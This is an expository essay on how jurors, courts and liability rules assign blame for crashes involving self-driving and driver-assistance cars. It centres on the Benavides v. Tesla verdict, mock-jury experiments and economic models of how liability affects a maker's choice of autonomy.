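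The main driving experiments questioned people individually, so they can't show whether groups treat machines differently. According to Secret München, researchers in Munich have used a staged trial with professional actors to explore who people hold responsible when a self-driving car has an accident. The audience votes on the verdict. Putting a human driver in the story at half the performances would be a simple way to look for differences in how audiences judge humans and machines.

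### Instructions and expert explanations

Jurors do not always follow the judge's instructions. Feigenson (2003), in *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, describes an experiment based on four real cases in which the courts had ultimately ruled out punitive damages, but 58 percent of the mock juries voted to award them. Juries that paid less attention to the instructions were more likely to do so. Viscusi (2002), in *Punitive Damages*, gave mock jurors model instructions for setting economically efficient awards and concluded that the jurors were unwilling or unable to follow them. An instruction to treat a machine like a human driver might therefore have little effect.

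Explaining how people work with machines may be more effective. In Avery's final experiment, 80 new participants read the story about the judge who followed an AI's biased bail recommendation. Half also read a passage on handoff research that stated plainly that a handoff sets the human up for failure. Participants who didn't read the passage put more of the fault on the judge, with an average of 38. Those who read it averaged 49, close to an equal split.

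With about 40 people in each group, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1 point to more than 20. Answers varied more among those who had read the passage. Avery suggests that some of these readers blamed the judge more after learning that people in that position tend to do badly.

In court, this information would probably come from an expert witness for the human operator. The manufacturer could then call its own expert to argue that the operator had proper training and plenty of warning. In the experiment, nobody contradicted the passage, so 11 points probably overestimates the effect of such testimony.

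Avery also suggests dividing the trial into stages. In lawsuits over the morning-sickness drug Bendectin, Judge Carl Rubin had the jury decide whether the drug caused birth defects before considering the company's liability. Jurors in a case about a handoff could likewise decide first what caused the accident. But Avery's participants gave much the same answers whether they were asked about proximate cause, legal liability or fault. Real jurors might carry one impression through both stages, unless the judge also held back the more emotional evidence until the second.

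Legal language may also affect how people judge, but the South Korean experiment *Understanding Attitudes toward Autonomous Vehicle in Tort Liability* may not settle whether it does. The researchers later added a group that judged without legal terms and showed it no video about the law, so any difference could come from the timing or the video instead of the wording.

### Knowing what the law requires

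The law may also affect what jurors think is morally right. In *Law's Halo and the Moral Machine* (Huang, 2019), 952 American adults read about a driverless car whose AI pilot, Charlie, swerves to avoid a falling tree and heads toward two cyclists. Charlie can hit them or crash into a ditch and seriously injure the car's owner in the back seat. In every version, Charlie chooses the ditch, but the law differs. Some participants read that the law required the car to protect its passengers first, some that it required the car to minimize casualties, and some that it did not address the question.

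| What the law said | Choice morally prohibited | Morally permissible | Morally required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect passengers first | 16% | 53% | 31% |
| Minimize casualties | 9% | 46% | 45% |
| Nothing | 8% | 57% | 35% |

When the choice broke the law, the share of people who thought it was wrong doubled, from 8 to 16 percent. Obeying the law did not reduce that share, although more people came to see the choice as a duty. This is consistent with the double-line experiment by Zhang and colleagues, in which people still blamed a machine more than a human when both had obeyed the law. A company whose car follows a legal rule might avoid some extra condemnation, but it might not be treated much more leniently.

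Huang did not include a human driver, so the experiment cannot show whether a clear law would narrow a gap between how much people blame machines and humans. In an earlier experiment about a person who could divert a runaway train, Huang found that the law influenced moral judgments of humans too.

The participants who thought Charlie's choice was wrong also said who bore some moral responsibility for it, and could name several parties. Of these participants, 66 percent named the company that created Charlie, 43 percent lawmakers, 32 percent the car's owner and 11 percent Charlie. A jury could not make the lawmakers or Charlie pay, so the result in court would depend on whom jurors shifted that part of the blame to, as in the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues.

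### Documents that put a price on lives

Carmakers have to decide whether a safer part is worth its cost, and written records of those decisions can anger jurors. In 1973 Edward Ivey, an engineer, prepared an analysis for General Motors that valued a life at $200,000. On that basis, preventing fatal fuel fires was worth about $2.20 per new car. The analysis came up in a lawsuit by six people severely burned when a speeding drunk driver hit their Chevrolet Malibu from behind. They argued that moving the fuel tank would have cost only $8.59 per car. In 1999 the jury awarded them $107.6 million in compensation and $4.8 billion in punitive damages. "We're just like numbers, I feel, to them," one juror said. The judge later cut the punitive award to about $1.1 billion.

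Viscusi's *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (2015) argues that the company's numbers were the problem. Economists at the time typically valued preventing a death at about $7 million. At that value, the safety benefit would have been $77 per car, far more than the cost of moving the tank.

Viscusi had earlier tested whether jurors would be more forgiving if a company's cost-benefit analysis placed a higher value on each life. In an experiment with 489 people eligible for jury service, a carmaker had not spent $40 million, or $400 per car, on a safer electrical system that would have prevented ten expected deaths. When the company had done no analysis, 85 percent of participants favored punitive damages, and the median award was $1 million. When it had weighed the cost against lives valued at $800,000 each, the median was $3.5 million. When it had used $3 million per life, the figure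 that US road-safety regulators used at the time, the median was $10 million.

Viscusi argues that jurors treated the company's figure as a starting point and felt they had to exceed it to send a message. That fits the increase from $3.5 million to $10 million. The increase from $1 million has another possible cause. The company that did no analysis also believed the risk was insignificant, so participants may have punished the other companies for knowingly accepting deaths. MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, was not surprised by the result, given the public outrage after Ford rejected an $11 safety change to its Pinto on similar grounds.

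Jurors may also have a defensible reason for punishing a company that made an economically sensible decision. Feigenson accepts the main findings of this research, which ExxonMobil partly funded, but objects that the researchers judge punitive damages almost entirely by whether they deter harm efficiently. Punitive damages are also retribution for conduct that people find reprehensible, and a juror could reasonably think that knowingly leaving a deadly part in a car is reprehensible.

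These reactions could increase the asymmetry between machines and humans in a real trial. Engineers have to decide in advance how readily a driverless car should brake for an object it cannot identify, and their simulation records may show how many collisions they expected at each setting. A driver who takes a small risk to save time leaves no such record. The main driving vignettes didn't include these documents, so they may understate how harshly jurors would treat a company that had them.

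Viscusi worries that companies will respond by not analyzing risks at all. Skipping the analysis might not help AI developers, since participants in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* were no more lenient toward a developer who had skipped evaluations than toward one who had ignored the results. But those participants rated responsibility, whereas Viscusi's set punitive awards.

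### Logs, replays and machine testimony

After a crash, a human driver can describe only what they remember seeing, but a driverless car may have a log of what its sensors detected and how its software responded. A log showing that the car detected a pedestrian two seconds before it braked could hurt the manufacturer's defense, much as an AI's mark on a scan hurts the defense of a radiologist who missed the bleed. But a log could also prove that braking earlier would have made no difference.

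Recordings can also direct attention to the human. In the video from Uber's fatal 2018 test-car crash, the safety driver looks down, then suddenly up, and gasps. Jurors can see her inattention immediately, but they would need an expert to explain what the software was doing then. A company that records the driver's face as well as the road may therefore strengthen its case against the driver.

Replaying footage of a crash may worsen hindsight bias, because jurors already know where the pedestrian will be. Dashcam footage would have the same effect in cases about human drivers. Replays would therefore widen the difference between how jurors blame machines and human drivers only if machines' failures were recorded more often or looked more avoidable.

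Sometimes the evidence is a conclusion that software has reached, such as an estimate of a car's speed or an AI's explanation of its own decision. Lawyers cannot cross-examine software as they would a witness. In 2025 the US federal courts invited comments on a proposed rule that would hold machine-generated evidence to the same standard of reliability as expert testimony when no expert presents it. An AI's explanation of its own decision may not help its maker much anyway, since ordinary explanations did not reduce blame in the hiring experiment by Lima and colleagues.

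### Who ends up on the jury

Before an American trial, lawyers can ask the judge to dismiss potential jurors who seem unable to be fair, and can usually remove a few others without giving a reason. A manufacturer might try to remove people who distrust driverless cars. This could achieve little, because Zhang and colleagues found that prior trust in the cars was almost unrelated to how much people blamed them. Lawyers may be more successful at removing people with relevant expertise, whom other jurors might defer to. Huang similarly excluded anyone who had attended law school or taken a course on AI.

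Huang excluded participants who misunderstood the story, as did Tobia and colleagues, but a juror who misunderstands the evidence usually stays on the jury. If such jurors rely more on their feelings about machines, experiments could understate the asymmetry, although Tobia and colleagues found similar results when they included everyone.

Where and when researchers recruit people seems to matter more. The extra blame for the human in Awad and colleagues' news story was much smaller in a nationally representative sample than in an online one. The penalty for a doctor who rejected an AI's standard advice also shrank by more than half between 2020 and 2023, perhaps partly because the samples differed. A lawsuit can take years to reach trial, so a company would learn more from testing its case on local people shortly before the trial than from any of these studies.

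### Which findings would survive a trial

The extra blame for a machine driving alone has a good chance of persisting at trial. Several research teams have found it, and it appeared when judges divided fault into percentages as a court would. Deliberation could plausibly increase it. But the effect is only about a third of a standard deviation, so it should matter mainly in close cases. If the log shows that a car did not respond to a pedestrian in plain view, most jurors would find against the manufacturer, as they would against a human driver who did the same.

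Jurors would probably also remain harsh on a doctor who dismissed a correct warning, because a lawyer could show them the scan with the AI's mark on it. Evidence about false alarms might help the doctor, but it clearly helped in only one of the two radiology stories.

The tendency to blame a human who has just taken over from a machine looks more fragile, since a short explanation largely removed it in the bail story. A manufacturer that expects jurors to blame the driver should expect the driver's lawyer to call an expert on handoffs. Even if that expert is persuasive, the driver's presence may still reduce the manufacturer's share of the fault, because the jury can assign some of it to the driver.

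Differences in the size of awards are the hardest to predict. Even among judges, the median award for pain and suffering was the same for the driverless taxi and the human driver, and discussion makes juries' punitive awards more erratic. When a self-driving car did nothing to cause a crash, people's willingness to hold its maker liable may never affect a verdict, because a judge can dismiss the claim before trial if the injured person has no evidence of negligence or a defect.

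## What real verdicts and settlements show

Few juries have decided a case about a crash in which a machine was doing part of the driving. The best-known verdict came in *Benavides v. Tesla*, which concerned Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned a third of the fault to Tesla and two-thirds to the driver, yet ordered Tesla to pay $243 million.

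### The Key Largo crash

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S home to Key Largo, Florida. He had turned on Autopilot, a Level 2 system, which required him to watch the road. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the undisputed facts. The car's cruise control would not exceed 45 mph on that kind of road, but McGee overrode it by pressing the accelerator and reached 62 mph while the car kept steering. Then he dropped his phone and bent down to find it.

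The road ended at a T-intersection with a stop sign. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tesla detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it sounded no alarm and did not brake. It hit the Tahoe, which struck the couple, killing Benavides and seriously injuring Angulo.

McGee admitted at once that he had not been looking. He later accepted that he could have seen the intersection from at least 1,000 feet away, and that stopping at signs was his job, not the car's. But he had expected the car to brake for an obstacle. "I trusted the technology too much," he testified (Condon, 2025, *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict*).

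Tesla's records showed that in three months of owning the car, McGee had collected 23 "strikeouts", which the system gives to drivers who ignore its warnings. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and carried on with Autopilot. On the last trip he already had one strikeout and was one chime away from another. Tesla recorded this misuse but did not significantly restrict his access to Autopilot.

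### Design, warnings and marketing

Benavides's family and Angulo made four claims against Tesla. Judge Beth Bloom threw out two before the trial, defective manufacturing and negligent misrepresentation (Fortune, 2025). The jury heard the other two, defective design and failure to give adequate warnings.

The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, lists three features the plaintiffs said the car should have had. Geofencing would have stopped McGee from using Autopilot on that road. A camera pointed at the driver could have detected that he was looking down. Automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane might have stopped the car before it reached the Tahoe.

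Geofencing was probably the easiest of these for a juror to accept. Tesla's manual restricted Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers, to highways and limited-access roads, but Tesla let drivers turn it on elsewhere. The car could evidently detect what kind of road it was on, because its cruise control had a lower maximum speed off the highway.

The plaintiffs had a harder time proving that the missing features had caused the crash. Their experts conceded that geofencing would not have stopped McGee from accelerating, and that he might have reached for his phone in a car without Autopilot. Other drivers had run the same stop sign without Autopilot. The experts replied that Autopilot had made McGee complacent. A juror could believe that and still put most of the fault on him, since an accident can have more than one cause.

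The plaintiffs also cited Tesla's marketing. In one commercial, Tesla said that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons", and Elon Musk, its chief executive, had predicted in 2017 that owners would be able to sleep in their moving cars in about two years. Nothing showed that McGee had seen the commercial or heard Musk's prediction, though he thought he had probably watched online videos, including one of people driving a Tesla hands-free. The marketing was therefore weak evidence of what had misled McGee, but better evidence that Tesla should have expected some drivers to trust Autopilot too much.

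Jurors also heard that Tesla had failed to hand over crash data, which the plaintiffs later obtained by other means. Tesla called this a mistake, and its post-trial motion (Tesla, 2025) pointed out that the judge had found no bad faith before the trial. But in October 2025 she sanctioned the company for "willful" and "deliberate" violations, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. She had also called the plaintiffs' use of some of Musk's statements "misleading" and "manipulative", according to *Tesla’s “Nuclear” Verdict* (2025), an account of the case by the law firm Hanson Bridgett. Because jurors heard evidence about both the machine and the company's behavior, the verdict cannot show how much they were reacting to each.

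### How the jury reached $243 million

The jury valued the losses at $129 million and put 33 percent of the fault on Tesla.

| | Full amount | Tesla's part |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation for Benavides's parents | $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Compensation for Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total | $329 million | $242.6 million |

In Florida, each defendant generally pays only its own share of compensation. The other $86.4 million was McGee's share, and he had already settled with the plaintiffs. The jury did not divide the punitive damages between Tesla and McGee, because that award punished Tesla for its own conduct.

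To award punitive damages, the jurors needed clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, which here meant a conscious disregard for people's safety. The judge told them to consider Tesla's financial resources but not to ruin the company. Tesla was worth about $1 trillion, so the $200 million punitive award was roughly 0.02 percent of its value.

The jury put 67 percent of the fault on McGee, but this reduced what Tesla owed by only about 26 percent. If the car had been driving alone, and the jury had put all the fault on Tesla and awarded the same punitive damages, the company would have owed $329 million. A firm that keeps a human in the car to share the blame gets limited protection if jurors think the firm behaved recklessly.

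Condon reports that Tesla refused the plaintiffs' offer to settle for $60 million. Tesla's share of the compensatory damages was less than that, so refusing cost it more than settling only because of the punitive damages.

### The appeal

Tesla asked Judge Bloom to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She refused in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, as Insurance Journal reported. Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. On July 9, business groups and the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed briefs supporting Tesla. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

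Tesla's main argument on liability is that McGee alone caused the crash, and that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented it. Florida law requires juries to judge a design by what was technically possible when the company made the product, which can include features that were not yet common. General Motors' Super Cruise, on sale since 2017, already combined geofencing with a camera that watched the driver. Tesla has a better argument about braking for obstacles outside the lane. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that a car with this feature might brake for hazards that were not there and be hit from behind.

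Tesla also wants a new trial, arguing that evidence about Musk, the missing data and other Autopilot crashes inflamed the jury. It points out that the jurors valued Angulo's losses at $70 million when his lawyers had asked for $54 million. The jurors may have been angry, or they may have thought his injuries were worse than the lawyers' figure implied.

The punitive award looks more vulnerable than the finding of fault. In February 2025 a Florida appeals court had barred punitive damages in a suit over the death of Jeremy Banner, who was driving a Tesla on Autopilot. Judge Kuntz's opinion (2025) held that Banner's estate had not shown the required level of negligence. *Tesla Wins Punitive Damages Appeal In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit* (Capriel, 2025) reports that the court saw too little proof that Tesla probably knew its system would cause death or serious injury. Tesla argues that the evidence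 in the two cases is essentially the same and that a federal court applying Florida law must follow the state court.

Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) adds that the jury found the driver primarily responsible. This point is weaker because punitive damages depend on recklessness, and a company can recklessly disregard safety even if it is only a minor cause of a crash.

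If the Eleventh Circuit allows punitive damages, it may still reduce them. Florida generally caps them at three times compensation, and Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla also relies on a pre-trial agreement with a similar limit. The dispute is over which compensation figure to triple. Tripling the full $129 million would set the cap at $387 million, so the award would stand. Tesla and the attorneys general want to triple only Tesla's share of the compensation. Tesla also argues that the US Constitution limits punitive damages in this case to that share.

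| If the court decides that | Punitive damages | Tesla's total |
|---|---|---|
| The award stands | $200 million | $242.6 million |
| The cap is three times Tesla's share | $127.7 million | $170.3 million |
| The limit is equal to Tesla's share | $42.6 million | $85.1 million |
| Florida law allows no punitive damages here | $0 | $42.6 million |
| Tesla is not liable | $0 | $0 |

How the court calculates the cap on punitive damages could matter to other companies. If the cap is based on the company's share of the compensation, every percentage point of fault that jurors assign to the driver lowers the maximum punitive award as well as the compensation the company owes. Each point would save Tesla $5.2 million in this case, instead of $1.3 million. Keeping a human at the wheel would then give companies much more protection from liability.

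### Two earlier verdicts for Tesla

Tesla won two jury trials over Autopilot in California in 2023. In April a Los Angeles jury decided a suit by Justine Hsu, whose Model S had swerved into a median on a city street in 2019. The airbag broke her jaw and knocked out teeth. She sought more than $3 million, but the jury awarded her nothing. Tesla had argued that its manual warned against using Autopilot on city streets. Jurors told Reuters that the company had made clear the car did not drive itself, and that they blamed her inattention.

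The other case arose from a 2019 crash in which Micah Lee's Model 3 left a highway east of Los Angeles at about 65 mph, hit a palm tree and caught fire. Lee died, and his two passengers, one of them an eight-year-old boy, were badly hurt. The plaintiffs blamed a steering fault and asked for $400 million. Tesla replied that Lee had been drinking and that it was unclear whether Autopilot was on. In October 2023 a jury in Riverside County found, by nine votes to three, that the car had no manufacturing defect.

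Who the victims were may explain part of the difference. Hsu was the driver, so the warnings were addressed to her and she had a chance to follow them. Benavides and Angulo were bystanders who had never agreed to anything. Marchant and Bazzi predicted in 2020 that warnings to a car's owner would not protect its manufacturer against claims by other people on the road. But having an innocent victim is not enough to win a case, since Lee's passengers were not driving either and they lost.

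The evidence probably mattered more in that case. The Riverside jurors had to decide whether a disputed steering fault existed and whether Autopilot had been on. In Miami, both sides agreed that Autopilot was engaged at least in part, and the data showed that the car had detected the Tahoe. The plaintiffs could argue that Tesla had designed the system to work that way and had known that drivers misused it, without needing to prove a malfunction.

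Marketing is the least certain explanation. The Los Angeles jury considered whether Tesla had concealed facts about Autopilot and found that it had not. The Miami jury heard more about Musk's promises, but it also heard about the missing data and McGee's strikeouts. The three trials differed in so many ways that nobody can tell which difference changed the result.

### Prosecutions of the people at the wheel

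Prosecutors have brought criminal charges against human operators in two fatal crashes. In March 2018 an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to Marchant and Bazzi, the car's sensors had reportedly detected her six seconds before impact, but Uber had disabled its automatic braking. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was not watching the road, and a television show was streaming on her phone.

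Uber settled with Herzberg's relatives within days of the crash. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging the company. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Federal investigators named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause of the crash, but they also criticized Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and for doing too little to counter people's tendency to stop paying attention to an automated system.

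The other prosecution concerned a privately owned Tesla. In December 2019 Kevin Aziz Riad's Model S left a freeway in Gardena, California, with Autopilot on, ran a red light at 74 mph and hit a Honda Civic. The crash killed Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. Prosecutors charged Aziz Riad with two counts of vehicular manslaughter. He pleaded no contest, and in June 2023 a judge sentenced him to two years of probation. He later had to pay $23,000 in restitution.

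In both cases the only person convicted was the one at the wheel, as one would expect from Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone. But both operators had neglected a duty they knew about, and neither went to prison. Both also gave up their right to a trial, so the cases show how prosecutors and judges treated them, but not how a jury would have. Prosecutors can usually prove that one person was reckless more easily than they can trace a reckless decision through an organization, so criminal law suits individuals better than companies. Civil courts can more easily make the company pay.

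### Settlements, and the cases that reach a jury

Since the Miami verdict, Tesla has settled several suits before trial. Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026) describes one that resembles the invented Yellow Cab case. In 2023, Johna Story, 71, got out of her car on an Arizona highway to direct traffic around a crash caused by sun glare. A Tesla using Full Self-Driving, a more advanced system that still needs a driver to supervise it, hit and killed her. Federal regulators are investigating whether glare can blind the system's cameras. Her daughter settled with Tesla for an undisclosed amount.

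In September 2026 Tesla settled another case, over the death of Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, whose Model S had hit a fire truck on a California freeway in 2023. Autopilot had been on for about 12 minutes. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* reports that the judge had found the name "Autopilot" to be "plausibly misleading" and had allowed the case to go to a jury. The terms of this settlement are also confidential.

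Settlements like these make the remaining verdicts a poor guide to what jurors in general would do. Suppose a claim is worth $10 million if the plaintiff wins, and a trial would cost each side $1 million. If both sides put the plaintiff's chances at 80 percent, the plaintiff expects to gain $7 million from a trial and the company expects to lose $9 million. Any settlement between those figures leaves both better off. If the company puts the plaintiff's chances at only 40 percent, it will pay no more than $5 million, which is less than the plaintiff would accept, so the case goes to trial. Juries therefore tend to see the cases the two sides judge differently, while clearer ones settle or never get that far.

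Weak claims also drop out. Marchant and Bazzi note that injured people's lawyers usually pay for these suits themselves and collect a fee only if they win, so they turn down cases that look too risky. Before the Miami trial, Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* noted that Autopilot had been implicated in more than a dozen American deaths without a significant finding of liability against Tesla. That record could have meant that jurors would side with the company, or that few juries had decided such cases.

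Settlements could bias the record of verdicts in either direction. If Tesla now settles the cases most likely to anger jurors, it will win a larger share of those that remain, even if jurors' attitudes stay the same. But a company may also settle a case it would probably win, to avoid publicity or to keep internal documents out of court. Outsiders could correct for this if they knew the amounts, since a payment of $50,000 and one of $50 million imply very different expectations about a jury, but the amounts are usually confidential.

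### Driverless cars and chatbots

The best-known early suits over fully driverless cars and chatbots ended without a jury, and there may not yet have been a jury verdict over serious harm from either. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise settled with her, reportedly for $8 million to $12 million. A jury would have had to separate the harm the human driver did from the harm the taxi did, and might also have heard that Cruise did not at first tell regulators about the dragging.

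In the most prominent early chatbot case, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots, killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims proceed, including claims that the chatbot was a defective product. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and several others.

Judges and tribunals have ruled on smaller chatbot disputes. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 because its chatbot had misinformed him about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2025 a judge in Georgia dismissed a radio host's defamation suit against OpenAI over a false accusation by ChatGPT, partly because the journalist who read it had not believed it. These rulings concern money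 and reputation, so they offer little guidance on how a jury would divide fault for a death.

### The 2020 forecast

Marchant and Bazzi predicted in 2020 that jurors would be particularly harsh on makers of autonomous vehicles, and that punitive damages would be the makers' greatest risk. They thought the risk would be highest if a company overstated its product's safety or seemed to have hidden or ignored a known problem. The forecast fit the Miami case well, as the plaintiffs accused Tesla of all these things and the punitive award was almost five times Tesla's share of the compensation.

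It fits the other cases less well. Two California juries awarded nothing, and in the Banner case an appeals court barred punitive damages before a jury could consider them. Marchant and Bazzi also doubted that a manufacturer could be liable for inadequate warnings if its car actively alerted an inattentive driver and the alerts worked as intended. McGee had received many alerts, and the jury still held Tesla liable. But he could clear each lockout by putting the car in park, and he heard no alarm before the crash.

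One large verdict was expected to encourage more suits. In June 2026 a Tesla crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed Martha Avila, who was 76. *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot* (Stan, 2026) reports that her family sued within a week, using much the same argument as the Miami plaintiffs. But Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that federal investigators found the driver had fully pressed the accelerator. A trial would test whether jurors still blame Tesla when the driver's own action looks like an even larger cause.

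However, the forecast was mainly about cars that drive themselves, and all three Tesla verdicts concern a system that needs a supervising driver. Juries have also made large punitive awards over ordinary technology. In 1999, a jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages over the position of a fuel tank in an ordinary Chevrolet. Those jurors thought the company had ignored a known danger. The Miami jurors may have been reacting to the same thing, and might have punished a maker of ordinary cars just as severely.

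## Economic models of how blame affects the choice of autonomy

A company can build a driving system that drives alone or one that assists a human who must supervise it. The experiments suggest that people assign blame differently for these two designs, and a company that expects this may choose its design partly for that reason.

### Comparing two designs

Suppose both designs do the same job and an average accident causes the same harm with either. The fully autonomous product has accident rate pA, and its maker pays b times the harm. If b is 1, the maker pays exactly what the victims lost, and anything above 1 is excess blame. The supervised product has accident rate pS, and its maker pays only a share s of the harm, because courts put the rest on the supervisor. The maker's expected liability is pA × b × harm for full autonomy and pS × s × harm for supervision. The harm cancels out, so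 on liability alone the maker prefers full autonomy only if

pA/pS ≤ s/b.

In the Yellow Cab experiment, judges put 52 percent of the fault on the driverless taxi and 43 percent on the human-driven one, which suggests a b of 52/43, or about 1.21. The Miami jury put 33 percent of the fault on Tesla, which suggests an s of 0.33. These values give an s/b of 0.27, so the autonomous product must be about 3.7 times as safe as the supervised one before its maker would prefer it.

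If 10,000 supervised cars have 100 accidents a year, each causing $100,000 of harm, the annual harm is $1,000 per car, of which the maker pays $330. An autonomous version with 40 accidents a year would cause $400 of harm per car, but its maker would pay about $484. Switching would prevent 60 accidents a year but raise the maker's liability by almost half.

These inputs are only illustrative. The judges were dividing fault between a taxi company and a careless pedestrian, so 52/43 is not a ratio of sums paid. In their awards for pain and suffering, the ratio of the averages was 1.29 and the ratio of the medians was 1. The 33 percent comes from a single verdict for the plaintiffs. If Tesla's two earlier wins in California counted as zeros, its average share would be 11 percent. The blame ratings collected by Awad and Levine suggest a share of almost half. The calculation also leaves out punitive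 damages, which could eliminate the advantage of a supervisor.

The table shows how many times as safe the autonomous product must be under different assumptions.

| Maker's share of the harm from the supervised product (s) | No excess blame (b = 1) | b = 1.21 | b = 1.29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 9.1 | 11.0 | 11.7 |
| 0.33 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 3.9 |
| 0.50 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

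The supervisor's share of the blame affects a maker's choice of autonomy much more than any hostility to machines does. Even if judges and jurors treated a machine exactly as they treat a human driver, a maker that paid for a third of the harm from its supervised product would still choose full autonomy only if it were at least three times as safe.

Liability is only one of the company's costs. In the example, full autonomy adds $154 a year to the liability for each car, far less than a taxi driver's wages. A taxi firm that employs its own safety drivers also usually has to pay for harm caused by their carelessness, so its s is close to 1. But a person who buys a car supervises it for free and can be held responsible separately. The model therefore predicts that liability will discourage full autonomy mainly in products sold to the people who will supervise them.

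### Buyers who foresee their share

The main objection to this model is that somebody still has to pay the other 67 percent. In the example, that costs the owners of supervised cars $670 a year each. If buyers foresee this, they will pay correspondingly less for the car, and the maker will bear the full $1,000 after all, partly in damages and partly in lost revenue. The condition then becomes

pA/pS ≤ 1/b,

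and full autonomy needs to be only about 1.2 times as safe. The autonomous version with 40 accidents now wins easily, at $484 against $1,000.

Buyers may foresee only part of the cost. If they foresee half of their share, the maker of the supervised car bears 66.5 percent of the harm, and full autonomy must be about 1.8 times as safe.

Some buyers ignore the cost of liability because they do not expect to pay it. Dawid and Muehlheusser (2020), in *Smart Products*, point out that many people have insurance, while others have too little money to pay a large claim. They cite an estimate that 13 percent of American motorists were uninsured in 2015. Insurance has this effect only if premiums do not depend on the model of car. If an insurer charges more for a model that crashes more often, buyers have a reason to avoid it.

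Other buyers would care about the risk but cannot judge it. Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021) note in *Liability for robots II* that a robot's design limitations tend to appear only after people have used it for a while, and that even the manufacturer may not know them when it sells the robot. Buyers may also misjudge how attentive they will be. Someone who intends to watch the road will expect to pay no damages, since a careful supervisor should not be at fault, but may not anticipate how boring it is to supervise a car that nearly always drives well.

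*Product safety, contracts, and liability* accepts that buyers who look ahead would pay more for a safer product, but in its model a firm may still use its contracts to disclaim liability and spend too little on safety, depending on how the product's benefits vary among customers. Such buyers also consider only the costs that fall on them. If a supervisor has neither insurance nor savings, an injured pedestrian bears the loss, and neither the buyer nor the maker has a financial reason to prevent it.

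### When liability favors safer technology

In *Punishing Robots*, Galasso and Luo (2019) use a similar model to study whether liability discourages innovation. A firm already sells one technology and can try to develop another. The firm's expected return from each technology is its profit minus the probability of an injury times the expected cost of an injury to the firm. This cost depends on the chance that the victim sues and includes staff time and damage to the firm's reputation, so even a fully insured firm bears some of it. The more the firm expects to gain from switching technologies, the more it spends on research.

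In this model, higher liability discourages technologies that are riskier than the existing one and encourages those that are safer. Liability matters most when the new technology would be only slightly more profitable than the existing one, because a large enough profit outweighs nearly any legal risk. Galasso and Luo review research on other industries, which has found both effects.

These models assume that an injury costs the firm the same whichever technology caused it. If supervisors take much of the blame, this assumption fails, and the result can reverse. Suppose courts doubled all damages in the earlier example, and buyers ignored the share they would owe. The maker would owe $660 for each supervised car and $968 for each autonomous one. The supervised car's liability advantage would grow from $154 to $308, even though it crashes two and a half times as often.

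One response would be to make manufacturers pay the supervisors' share as well. But Galasso and Luo caution that while machines still need supervision, manufacturers may find it too costly to monitor each user, so users need some liability to make them take precautions and get proper training. Surgeons using a robot, for instance, should be ready to continue without it if it fails. Users who face liability may also demand products that are easier to use safely. The best s is therefore probably below 1, at least for users who can help prevent harm.

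### How liability affects the launch date

A company also has to decide when its product is safe enough to sell. Dawid and Muehlheusser study this decision with a model of a single company developing autonomous cars, which compete with conventional ones. The company invests in safety over many years, chooses when to launch and sets the price. It pays for a fraction of the harm from accidents, in addition to the liability that makers of conventional cars already face. Buyers know how safe the cars are but do not bear all of the remaining harm.

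The model was fitted to the American car market, with an average price of $34,800, about $39,000 of harm per accident and 7.4 insurance claims a year for every 100 cars. Greater liability makes the cars safer in the long run, but it delays the launch and reduces sales, so early spending on safety earns the company less. During the first eight years, the company makes the most progress on safety if it has no additional liability. The strictest liability that the project can survive, under which the company pays for 29 percent of the harm, produces the safest cars only after about 20 years. If the company has to pay more than that, it never develops the product.

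Excess blame could therefore matter most for a project that is barely worthwhile. If lawmakers intended the company to pay 25 percent of the harm, but courts awarded 1.21 times that amount, the company would pay about 30 percent and abandon the project. The analogy is rough, because in Dawid and Muehlheusser's model the buyer pays less when the company pays more, whereas excess blame raises the total payment.

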